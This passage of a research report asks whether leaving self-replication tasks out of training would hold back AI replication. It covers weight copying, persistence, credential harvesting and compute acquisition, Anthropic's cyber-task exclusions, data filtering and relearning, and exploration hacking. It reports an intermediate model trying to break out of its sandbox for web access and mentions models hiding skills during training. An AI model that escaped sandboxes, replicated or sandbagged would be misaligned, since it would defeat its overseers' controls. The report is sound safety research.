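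Training on search tasks raised the larger model's shopping score by 18.5 points because the agent learned to write better queries and pick out the relevant facts, which shopping also requires. Training in the grid world cut the model's shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3 because the grid world lists the available actions at every step, and the agent had come to depend on that list.

Weak transfer from each task can add up to a large gain when there are many tasks. The larger model's gain outside its training domain was about 8 percent of its gain within it. If the similarity in the invented example is 0.08, the 980 other tasks contribute about 78 units, and exclusion removes only a fifth of the gain. This estimate treats a whole training run as a single step, so it is only a rough guide.

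*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a clearer failure to carry over, in a much larger model. An earlier release, trained by reinforcement learning only on coding and search, did no better than the imitation-trained starting point on three tests of tool use. One test covers customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies, and the other two involve working with outside software. Reinforcement learning on made-up general tasks, such as planning a three-day trip under a budget, improved all three scores substantially. The final collection had only 4,417 of these general tasks, compared with 24,667 for coding and 50,275 for search.

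A lot of coding practice doesn't automatically improve everything an agent does. This matters more for the parts of replication that involve websites, accounts and payments than for copying and running a model, which an agent mostly does at a command line, as in coding.

It is also hard to tell in advance which tasks will transfer. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained agents on one of four environments and tested them on the other three. Training on a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid prepared agents better for simulated laboratory work than training on a household simulator did, even though the laboratory tasks closely resemble the household ones. The amount of information the agent had to read at each step and the amount of planning the task required predicted transfer better than realism or similar wording did.

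This is a problem for any broad exclusion rule. A classifier that reads task instructions can find tasks that resemble replication, but it may miss the ones that most improve replication skill, because their instructions may describe something quite different.

### Knowledge, habits and procedures

A coding task could make a model better at replicating by strengthening its knowledge from pretraining, its general work habits, or specific procedures. Excluding replication-relevant tasks affects each differently.

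During pretraining, a model learns what commands do, where programs usually keep their settings, and how cloud services work. Leaving tasks out of reinforcement learning removes none of this knowledge, which may also help skills practiced on other tasks transfer to the excluded ones. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, reports strong transfer for mathematics, code and science, which pretraining data cover heavily, and very little for abstract logic, which they cover less. In pretraining coverage, server administration is surely closer to code than to abstract logic.

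Yao and colleagues think reinforcement learning mainly improves general habits, such as looking around before acting, checking the result, and trying something else after an error. They predicted whether an attempt had succeeded using either the list of which of 60 command-level skills it contained or the agent's behaviour across the attempt. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. After reinforcement learning, predictions based on behaviour scored 0.74, while those based on the list of skills scored only about 0.55.

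The agent's habits also changed in domains it had not practised, which fits the results for security tasks. But a habit associated with success doesn't necessarily cause it. When Yao and colleagues rewarded the agent for checking its work, it checked more often but scored no better. Its scores did rise when they penalised it for repeating itself.

Specific procedures are sequences of steps for a particular job, such as getting a large model to run across several processors. Exclusion is most likely to work for these, provided that no other task teaches the same steps. However, Yao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did little to change which skills their agent used, and skills that were rare before training mostly stayed rare.

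Their model seems to have learned procedures by imitation, before reinforcement learning. They compared models trained on two sets of about 13,600 recorded attempts, one with almost no examples of running code or installing software and the other much broader. The two models scored about the same after imitation, but the one trained on the broader set scored well above the other during reinforcement learning. A developer that excludes replication tasks only from reinforcement learning could therefore miss the stage at which the model learns the steps.

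Exclusion may work better on imitation examples than on reinforcement-learning environments. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, imitation training on one subject lowered scores on the others by an average of 5.1 points, whereas reinforcement learning raised them. If skills learned by imitation transfer less, removing the examples of a procedure should leave the model fewer other ways to learn it. This is a guess based on small models, though, and a run with 100 million rollouts could well teach procedures that a run on a few thousand environments cannot.

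A model can also learn to operate a computer from tasks that aren't about computers. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) proposes training models on general questions inside a sandbox, so that they learn to explore it without specialised agent tasks. A filter designed to remove operations work would probably leave all of these questions in.

### What matters most for each activity

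The judgements below are inferences from the transfer studies and the replication tests taken together. None of those experiments separated knowledge, habits and procedures for the four activities.

General habits probably matter most for copying weights and getting the copy to run. The commands are in public guides, and any recent model has very likely seen them in pretraining. In the Palisade experiment, GPT-5 failed to start a server even after copying the weights, which suggests that it struggled to diagnose and fix errors more than that it didn't know how to copy a file. Coding practice trains models to diagnose and fix errors. Knowing specific procedures should matter more for very large models, which are harder to set up, and for software that appeared after pretraining ended. Getting weights out of protected storage is a different problem, with fewer counterparts in ordinary coding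 and operations work.

One part of persistence, surviving a reboot, takes a little standard knowledge and some care. In 2023, an agent built on Claude failed at this in a harness-restart task set by Kinniment and colleagues. It knew which tool to use and set up a schedule, but it guessed where the harness was instead of looking. It then tested its work with a command that would have shut the agent down if the harness had really been running on that machine. The agent knew enough to do the task but worked carelessly. Years of coding training have presumably corrected this in newer models, and excluding persistence tasks would not have prevented that improvement.

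Ordinary work gives an agent little reason to practise the specific procedures needed to resist someone who is trying to remove the program, so excluding tasks that teach them could make a noticeable difference. Pretraining still supplies some of the knowledge, since security researchers publish a lot about how malicious programs survive.

Credential harvesting probably depends most on the habit of searching thoroughly when something is missing. The 2023 researchers gave finding a password in a file system as an example of a task that was easy for the models of the time. Debugging rewards the same kind of search for a configuration file or an error message, so excluding tasks about credentials would remove little of the skill. Obtaining credentials by exploiting a weakness depends more on specific procedures, and Anthropic's decision to leave cybersecurity tasks out of one model's training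 is a better test of whether excluding tasks removes that skill.

Acquiring compute without authorization probably depends most on specific procedures. Models could already rent machines in RepliBench, so the difficult parts are getting past an identity check and, for an agent without funds, raising money. Coding provides little practice at either, and the DeepSeek comparison suggests that training on coding and search doesn't carry over well to dealing with other services. Exclusion could therefore keep a model noticeably weaker at these steps, unless the developer also trains it on everyday web tasks such as filling in forms and opening accounts. Many developers want agents that can do those tasks, and the practice environments would look harmless.

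## Anthropic's models trained without cybersecurity tasks

The closest real case to the exclusion proposal is Anthropic's decision not to train certain commercial models on cyber tasks. In its 24 July 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic says it intentionally avoided training the model on these tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8 two months earlier.

It isn't clear how much Anthropic excluded. In the model's system card, Anthropic says only that it "did not deliberately train" Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, so some security work may have been included by chance. The statement also doesn't define a cybersecurity task. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* describes the exclusion as covering offensive tasks, which would be much narrower than a rule that also excluded patching and secure configuration.

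Cybersecurity tasks also overlap only partly with the four activities on the exclusion list. They cover breaking into other people's machines, which is one way to harvest credentials or acquire compute, but have little to do with copying weights or running a model.

### Four tests and three models

Anthropic compared Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5, a more restricted model that was better at hacking than either. The safeguards that normally block such requests were off. Four of the tests have published scores for all three models:

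- ExploitBench gives the model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model has to write an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to take control, and gets credit for up to 16 steps along the way.
- The Firefox 147 test starts from crashes that an earlier Claude model found in an old version of the browser. The model has to turn them into a working exploit, with some of the browser's usual defences removed. It gets 250 trials.
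- OSS-Fuzz gives the model about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects and no hints. The model has to find a flaw by itself and then develop it as far as it can, so the test measures finding and exploiting separately.
- CyScenarioBench, built by Irregular, simulates whole attacks with several dependent stages, complete with employees and monitoring that responds. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

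The last column of the table is Opus 5's score divided by Mythos 5's.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 relative to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any finding | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 72% |
| Firefox 147, trials with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 59% |
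| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but exploited them less often. The lowest ratio of Opus 5's successes to Mythos 5's, 31 percent, is also the least reliable, because it compares only 4 successes with 13. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5 percent of the time.

In the Firefox trials, Opus 5 fell behind Mythos 5 mainly in completing exploits. It made at least partial progress in 218 trials, almost as many as Mythos 5's 225, but turned only 131 of those into a full exploit (60 percent), while Mythos 5 finished 221 (98 percent). Opus 4.8 had finished 13 percent. The pattern was similar but weaker on ExploitBench. When prompted to keep trying, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 of the 16 steps and Mythos 5 averaged 10.80, a much smaller difference than in full exploits.

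### Why finding flaws came almost free

Finding security flaws is similar to ordinary debugging. An agent has to work out what is wrong with software before it can repair it, and collections of coding tasks reward this constantly. In an example from Anthropic's announcement, Opus 5 traced a real bug in an open-source package manager to its cause and also fixed a case that the community's own patch had missed. Programming work normally ends with the repair, and hardly anyone needs a coding agent to exploit the bug to take control of somebody's browser, so ordinary tasks give much less practice at exploitation.

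This is an inference from the scores, but it fits the transfer experiments, where general habits carried over between types of task more readily than specific procedures.

The omission did not keep Opus 5 from learning to write exploits, though. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, full exploits on ExploitBench went from 2 to 99, although Anthropic says it left cyber tasks out of both models. The share of Opus 4.8's shortfall that Opus 5 made up is

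(Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

This is 75 percent (97/130) for ExploitBench, 99 percent for finding flaws in OSS-Fuzz, 55 percent for Firefox, 41 percent for CyScenarioBench and 31 percent for complete exploits in OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic attributes the improvement to the model becoming more capable in general. The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute sees a similar trend across developers, with attack skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of progress in autonomy and programming.

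### The Institute's network attacks

The AI Security Institute gave an earlier version of Opus 5 three simulated networks to attack, starting with a foothold inside each one. The model completed the attack on a small company's network in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. These tests complicate the view that Opus 5 is good at finding flaws but weaker at exploiting them.

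On a similar network with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. In a simulated industrial plant, it averaged more steps than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, the only model to have finished that attack. The Institute judges the three models similarly capable of attacking small company networks with weak security.

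So the omission seems to have made little or no difference on the Institute's networks, possibly because they contain common weaknesses, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. Exploiting these is closer to systems administration than writing a browser exploit is. CyScenarioBench fits this explanation less well, because it also tests long attacks and Opus 5 did clearly worse on it than Mythos 5. Its monitoring responds to the attacker, whereas nobody defends the Institute's networks during a test. Opus 5 may have more trouble when defences respond, but nine challenges are too few to tell.

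### How long the gap lasted

The delay matters more for policy than the scores do, because a skill that appears a few weeks late is nearly as worrying as one that appears on time. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Opus 5 followed on 24 July, 57 days after Opus 4.8 and 45 days after Mythos 5.

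For a rough estimate, suppose that the Opus models kept improving at the same daily rate after Opus 5 as between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. They would then reach Mythos 5's score after

delay in days = 45 + 57 × (Mythos 5 − Opus 5) / (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8)

| Measure | Gap still to close | Gain in 57 days | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, any finding | 0.6 points | 40.9 points | 46 days |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 33 | 97 | 64 days |
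| Firefox 147, full exploits | 36.0 points | 43.6 points | 92 days |
| CyScenarioBench | 13.3 points | 9.3 points | 127 days |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 9 | 4 | 173 days |

That gives about six weeks for finding flaws and two to six months for exploiting them. Two data points are a poor basis for a trend, and release dates don't show when a model first gained a skill.

The delay is longer when measured from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in early April. In the system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found something in 76.7 percent of OSS-Fuzz targets and wrote a full exploit in 70.8 percent of Firefox trials. Three and a half months after Mythos Preview, Opus 5 passed the OSS-Fuzz figure but was still well short of the Firefox one.

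The next Opus model, Opus 5.5, came out on 22 September. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it costs 40 percent less to run than Opus 5. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card. Mythos 5.1 had done at least as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's cyber tests, and substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of them. So within 105 days of Mythos 5's release, a cheaper line of models had caught up at exploiting flaws as well.

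It is unclear from the summary of Opus 5.5's cyber results whether Anthropic again kept cyber tasks out of training. If it did, general progress closed the whole gap in about three and a half months, and the two longest estimates in the table are too high. If it didn't, Anthropic stopped excluding these tasks less than four months after releasing Opus 4.8. Either case is discouraging for anyone hoping that exclusion would hold a skill back for years.

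### What else could explain the gap

Opus 5 is worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. The lack of cybersecurity tasks in its training is a natural explanation, mainly because the two models are otherwise so similar. On Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error.

But Mythos 5 is probably a larger model. Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, and price is some indication of size. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* points out that Anthropic hasn't disclosed Opus 5's number of weights, architecture or training methods. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributes only part of the gap to the missing cyber tasks and thinks most work doesn't need what a Mythos-sized model adds. Long exploits could be among the exceptions.

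Anthropic's biology tests make this more plausible. On short, well-defined biology tasks, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better. Anthropic also asked each model to plan a 24-hour protein-design project to produce 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second, because it got stuck checking its own work. Anthropic doesn't attribute this to missing training tasks. Opus 5 might fail to finish exploits for the same reason, in which case leaving out cyber tasks would have had less effect than the scores suggest.

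It is also unclear what Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on. The company says it didn't explicitly train the earlier Mythos Preview to hack, though outsiders have questioned this. If Mythos 5 wasn't deliberately trained on cybersecurity tasks either, then neither model in the comparison was, and something else must explain the gap between them.

Accidental hacking practice would bias the result in the other direction. During internal use, an intermediate version of Opus 5 tried to get web access from inside a sandbox by a method similar to one that Mythos Preview had exploited in its training environments. The attempt failed because this sandbox didn't have the same fault. Opus 5 may have learned the method in the same faulty environments, or from synthetic data that Anthropic made with other models. If it learned hacking skills this way, a more complete exclusion would have limited its hacking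 ability more.

Separating these explanations would require training the same model once with cyber tasks and once without, and Anthropic hasn't published such a comparison. The confounds mostly affect the comparison with Mythos 5. They explain much less of the jump from 2 full exploits with Opus 4.8 to 99 with Opus 5, unless Anthropic excluded cyber tasks more strictly from Opus 4.8's training than from Opus 5's.

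### Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7

Sonnet 5, a smaller Claude model released on 30 June, was also not deliberately trained on cybersecurity tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026). Anthropic said its general performance approached that of Opus 4.8, but Sonnet 5 wrote no full exploits on ExploitBench and solved 3.3 percent of the CyScenarioBench challenges, compared with 24.4 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic thinks any cyber skill the model has probably comes from its general capabilities.

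The three models without deliberate cybersecurity training produced 0, 2 and 99 full exploits. The difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is about three times the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. A regulator who knew only that a developer had left out cybersecurity tasks would know very little about how dangerous the model was.

Anthropic had taken a different approach with Opus 4.7, released in April. During training, it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, as quoted by ITPro, meaning to lower them more than other skills. Quartz (2026) says Anthropic deliberately pulled the model back. In the quoted wording, Anthropic is more tentative and doesn't say whether it removed tasks, penalised certain behaviour or did something else.

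Outsiders cannot tell how much the experiment reduced Opus 4.7's cyber ability without a version of the model that skipped it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, summarised the model's cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.7 was better overall, which would be consistent with a modest reduction. Six weeks later, Opus 4.8 wrote full exploits in 8.8 percent of Firefox trials, compared with 1.2 percent for Opus 4.7. It also reproduced 78.8 percent of the known flaws in CyberGym, another security test, up from 73.1 percent. On OSS-Fuzz, however, the two were about equal, and Opus 4.7 got further on its best few targets.

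### From hacking tests to replication

These results are most relevant to the break-in, and mainly to breaking into well-built software. The targets in the Palisade experiment were much easier, and even Opus 4.6 almost always took control of them. A model as weak as Opus 5 at finishing browser exploits would probably still have replicated in that experiment. Leaving cybersecurity tasks out of training would matter more if the only machines with suitable processors were well defended.

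The evidence on credential harvesting is only indirect. Reused credentials were among the weaknesses in the Institute's networks, and Opus 5 showed no clear disadvantage on those networks, but the Institute didn't report separately how well the models found or used credentials.

None of the tests measured whether a model could copy weights, get a copy to run, persist, or rent machines. Self-replication appears in the system card for Opus 5 only as one category in a test of whether an automated attacker could get past the model's safeguards, and Anthropic gives no score for replication itself.

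The closest evidence on deployment comes from Anthropic's AI research tasks, which involve training models and making them run faster. Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on three of the six published tasks, nearly matched it on a fourth and did worse on the other two. On the harder of two tasks about speeding up language-model training, it achieved a 14-fold improvement, compared with 8-fold for Mythos 5. Leaving out cyber tasks doesn't seem to have reduced performance much in this area, though Opus 5 might have scored higher with them. The model also still has plenty of skill at handling other models, which is useful for getting a copy to run.

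Like finding software flaws, most of the work after a break-in is also done for ordinary purposes. If the Opus results are a guide, excluding tasks about copying and serving models would delay those skills by weeks, unless the exclusion also covered authorised versions of those tasks.

Anthropic's safeguards affect what its models do for users far more than excluding cybersecurity tasks from training does. With the safeguards on, Opus 4.8 reproduced 1 percent of CyberGym's flaws instead of 78.8 percent. They check the model's activity while it runs and pass suspicious requests to a separate classifier, so a copy of only the weights on another machine would not have them. The copy would still have any reduction in skill that came from excluding the training tasks, which is a reason to value even a modest reduction.

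## Measuring the effect, and how fast the skills return

A controlled experiment would train several copies of one model identically except for the choice of tasks, then measure how well each copy replicates. The comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 was not controlled in this way. The design is fairly simple, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment for replication tasks.

### Five versions of one model

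The experiment starts from a single pretrained model and trains it on different selections of tasks. Each selection is called an arm.

| Arm | Tasks removed |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| Narrow exclusion | Every task on the exclusion list |
| Small random removal | The same number of tasks, chosen at random |
| Broad exclusion | The listed tasks and their ordinary twins |
| Large random removal | As many random tasks as the broad exclusion removes |

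The random removals are controls. A model that trains on a smaller collection may do slightly worse at everything, and a comparison with the full arm would blame that on the missing replication tasks. A better estimate is

effect of exclusion = success after random removal − success after exclusion

This matters most for the broad exclusion, which could remove close to half of a collection like the one Shen and colleagues built. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of control to check a method for tracing which documents a model had learned from. The retrained model's accuracy fell significantly more when they removed the documents the method ranked as most influential than when they removed the same amount at random.

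Every arm should get the same number of updates, and the exclusion should also cover the imitation examples.

Testers can score the replication test using the eight milestones from Air and colleagues. Four cover the break-in, starting with finding the target application, and four cover the copying, ending with an answer from the new copy. Weaker models produce little data on the later milestones because most attempts fail before reaching them, so testers can start some attempts with access to the target already granted. Persistence and acquiring compute need separate tests.

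Evaluators should also test the model from each arm on ordinary coding and office work. If the narrow exclusion lowered those scores as much as it lowered the replication scores, it would have made the model weaker in general, and a developer could get that result at lower cost by training less.

### How many attempts

Suppose one arm replicates with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂. The usual standards are 5 percent significance, meaning a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when the arms are really equal, and 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of attempts needed in each arm is then about

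n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The first three rows of the table start from Opus 4.6's success rate of 81 percent, and the last from Qwen3.5-122B's 19 percent.

| Success in the control arm | Success after exclusion | Attempts per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 60% | 73 |
| 81% | 71% | 285 |
| 81% | 76% | 1,060 |
| 19% | 9.5% | 210 |

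Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many attempts. The 36 attempts behind Opus 4.6's result would be enough to detect only a drop to about 50 percent or lower.

Still, each attempt takes only 30 to 60 minutes, so 285 attempts in each of the five arms would take 700 to 1,400 hours of machine time. Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments in their study.

The targets also have to be difficult enough. If the full and exclusion arms both succeed 98 percent of the time, the test can't show whether exclusion weakened the model.

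### How many training runs

All those attempts measure one trained model per arm very precisely. But training is partly random, because the task order and the model's attempts during training vary, so a second run on the same tasks would produce a somewhat different model. This variation alone could produce an observed gap of 10 points.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe discovering this while teaching models to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks building new training sets to raise a disappointing score before they retrained one model three times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent, a wider spread than any effect they had been trying to explain.

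If an experiment trains k models per arm and tests each of them m times, the uncertainty in an arm's average success rate has two sources:

variance = σ² / k + p(1 − p) / (k × m)

Here σ is the standard deviation between training runs. More attempts per run reduce only p(1 − p) / (k × m), the variance from luck in individual attempts, so reducing σ² / k requires more training runs. The Greek results had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The next table compares that with a standard deviation of 1 point, for success rates of around 75%.

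| Training runs per arm | Attempts per trained model | Smallest detectable difference, σ = 1 point | Smallest detectable difference, σ = 4.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285 | 10.7 points | 20.1 points |
| 1 | 2,850 | 5.1 points | 17.7 points |
| 5 | 57 | 10.1 points | 12.6 points |
| 5 | 285 | 4.8 points | 9.0 points |

When σ is 4.4 points, spreading the original 285 attempts over five models helps a lot, but making ten times as many attempts on a single model barely helps. The number of attempts matters more when σ is 1 point. One run per arm isn't enough to determine which of these columns applies, so an experiment needs several runs per arm in either case.

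Published figures for σ vary widely. The Greek study used imitation, and reinforcement learning may give a smaller σ. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three reinforcement-learning runs from the same starting model scored between 46.8 and 48.8 percent on machine-learning tasks, a standard deviation of 1 point. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports 0.7 to 1 point for a coding model with 7 billion weights and at most half a point for one with 32 billion. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents chose how to train a small Qwen model, most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, but one for coding was 6.9.

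Replication is probably one of the noisier skills to measure, because an attempt has to get through every stage. If an unlucky run lowers the success rate of three stages by 5 percent each, overall success falls by 14 percent.

### What smaller runs can show

Repeating large training runs is expensive. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a run of 100,000 processor-hours on a model with only 8 billion weights. An experiment with five arms and five such runs per arm would take 2.5 million processor-hours, which would cost roughly $5 million to $11 million at rental prices of $2 to $4.50 an hour. A leading developer could afford that, but few university groups could. The same experiment on a leading model would cost far more.

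That study also found that stable training methods improve along predictable curves, so short runs can be used to forecast the results of long ones. However, the forecasts were for validation performance, not performance on tasks left out of training. Smaller runs are good for estimating σ, finding faults in the set-up and seeing which exclusion has the larger effect, but they are much less reliable for estimating the size of that effect.

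A pretraining experiment suggests that a small run could greatly underestimate the effect. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and the effect grew with model size. With individual medical tokens removed, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. They couldn't use medical exam questions to compare their smaller models, because even the unfiltered ones were too weak to show a difference.

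The effect of excluding replication tasks could just as well shrink as models get larger, if larger models need less practice to combine what they already know. It is probably best to run the experiment at two or three model sizes and see whether the effect grows or shrinks.

The experiment could use models as large as Qwen3.6-27B, which replicated in 33 percent of attempts, leaving room for the rate to rise or fall. Detecting a fall from 33 to 23 percent would take about 315 attempts per arm, before allowing for variation between runs.

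### Relearning as a second outcome

A developer needs to know both how much exclusion lowers the success rate straight after training and how quickly further training restores it. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, including someone who steals them or downloads an open-weight model. If the missing skill returns after an hour of fine-tuning, exclusion offers little protection against these people. It could still help with a closed model that stays on its developer's servers.

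The experiment should therefore then train each arm on fresh replication tasks and count the steps it takes to match the full arm. The tester should look for the fastest training method separately for each arm, because badly tuned retraining makes the protection look better than it is. Rathi and Radford similarly chose the learning rate separately for each of their models.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the most encouraging evidence in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter removed 8 to 9 percent of documents, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, lasting more than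 ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the added safeguards.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is still a low barrier in absolute terms. Their fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost around $150 to rent. They think good data would be the greater obstacle, since the question sets and documents they used cost over $200,000 to build. Data is probably less of an obstacle for replication, because a program can check whether a copy works and the model generates its own training data.

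The filtered models also did well on questions about the missing biology when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Similarly, an agent with internet access could look up how to serve a model, and notes from earlier copies would also help it. A test of recovery should therefore include giving the model documentation, as well as training it further.

### A challenge to Deep Ignorance

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that much of this resistance had little to do with missing knowledge. A language model multiplies certain pairs of internal quantities, called queries and keys. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves each product the same:

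(α × q) · (k / α) = q · k

The model therefore behaves exactly as before, but fine-tuning updates its weights differently, so it can learn faster or slower.

They tested rescaling on O'Brien's models, fine-tuning each for 293 updates. Without rescaling, the filtered model reached 58.5 percent accuracy on the training questions, compared with 68.9 percent for the unfiltered model. After rescaling, the filtered model reached 69.3 percent. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one.

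On questions outside the fine-tuning data, the rescaled filtered model scored 54 percent and the unfiltered model 60 percent, so filtering may still have had some effect. The experiment had only three runs per condition and stopped far short of 10,000 steps. Its conclusion that filtering may offer little or no resistance therefore seems too strong. But the experiment does show that slow recovery under one method of fine-tuning is weak evidence that recovery will be slow under another.

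### Omitted, or learned and then suppressed

The main alternative to leaving data out is unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose something it has learned. Unlearned skills usually come back fast. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), one unlearning method reduced Qwen3-8B's score on a test of hazardous biology from 64.8 to 38.9 percent, but 25 steps of fine-tuning brought it back to 61 percent. A newer method slowed the recovery, but the score still reached 58.4 percent after 100 steps. Fine-tuning on other subjects can also undo unlearning. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 400 ordinary examples brought the success rate of attempts to draw out harmful answers back up to about 40 percent.

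In direct comparisons, omission lasts longer than unlearning, but how much longer depends on how thorough the omission is. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared the two as ways to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. The unlearned model recovered after fine-tuning on 13 million tokens of biology, while a model that had never seen the biology articles needed 85 million. Also omitting related subjects such as medicine and chemistry raised this only to 92 million. For Rathi and Radford's largest models, recovery took 13 times as much training after removing individual medical tokens as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after removing whole medical documents.

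Excluding replication tasks from reinforcement learning falls somewhere between omission and unlearning. The skills should return much faster than in *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered the pretraining data. This is an untested guess, but the matched arms would make it easy to check.

### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, skilled staff and good data, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system to train it for biology and for hacking.

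The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had learned to use a web browser better. Its hacking ability hardly improved, even after training on 264 practice challenges. On the hardest set of challenges the gain was within the margin of error, and on five simulated networks the model never succeeded without hints. It still generally scored below OpenAI's o3 in both areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the "High" risk level in either area.

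Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the hacking failures to the model's general weaknesses as an agent. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. It had already been through a lot of general agent training, so they weren't surprised that more practice at hacking added little.

This is good news about relearning for that model, but it weakens the case for exclusion. If a model is held back by its general skill as an agent, withholding the specialised tasks makes little difference. As general skill improves, that barrier to misuse goes away whether or not the developer excluded anything. Models have become far better agents since August 2025, so the same fine-tuning might achieve much more today.

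Some cheap attempts at improvement do succeed. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), researchers raised an agent's score on a set of hacking challenges by more than 40 percent with under $36 of computing. Fine-tuning was only one of the ways they spent it, and the challenges were easier than OpenAI's simulated networks.

### Why facts are easier to withhold than procedures

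Most of the evidence that leaving something out of training has a lasting effect concerns factual knowledge. A fact about a particular virus may appear in only a few documents, so a filter that catches those documents removes the fact. But a procedure, such as finding out why a program won't start, appears in some form in a vast number of documents about other things.

Ruis and colleagues found this difference when they estimated how strongly each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question, and the most influential ones often contained the answer (for 55 percent of the questions, in the smaller model's case). The most influential documents for the mathematical questions almost never contained the answer. Instead, the same documents tended to help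 with many problems of the same type, often by demonstrating a method in formulas or code. The mathematics was very simple, and the study didn't test whether a method carries over from one type of problem to another.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar limit. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text.

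Even for facts, a partial filter may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology collections in gpt-oss's pretraining, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount.

Replication consists mostly of procedures. The most fact-like parts are details of the developer's own systems, such as where it stores its weights and how its internal tools work. Few public documents contain these details, so a developer could probably keep a model from learning them by leaving internal documents and code out of training.

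### Models that hold back

A low score can also mean that a model isn't trying. One way to check is to train the model with reinforcement learning, because rewarding success should bring out any skill it has been hiding. But reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model attempts, so a model could keep a skill hidden by never using it during training, which researchers call exploration hacking.

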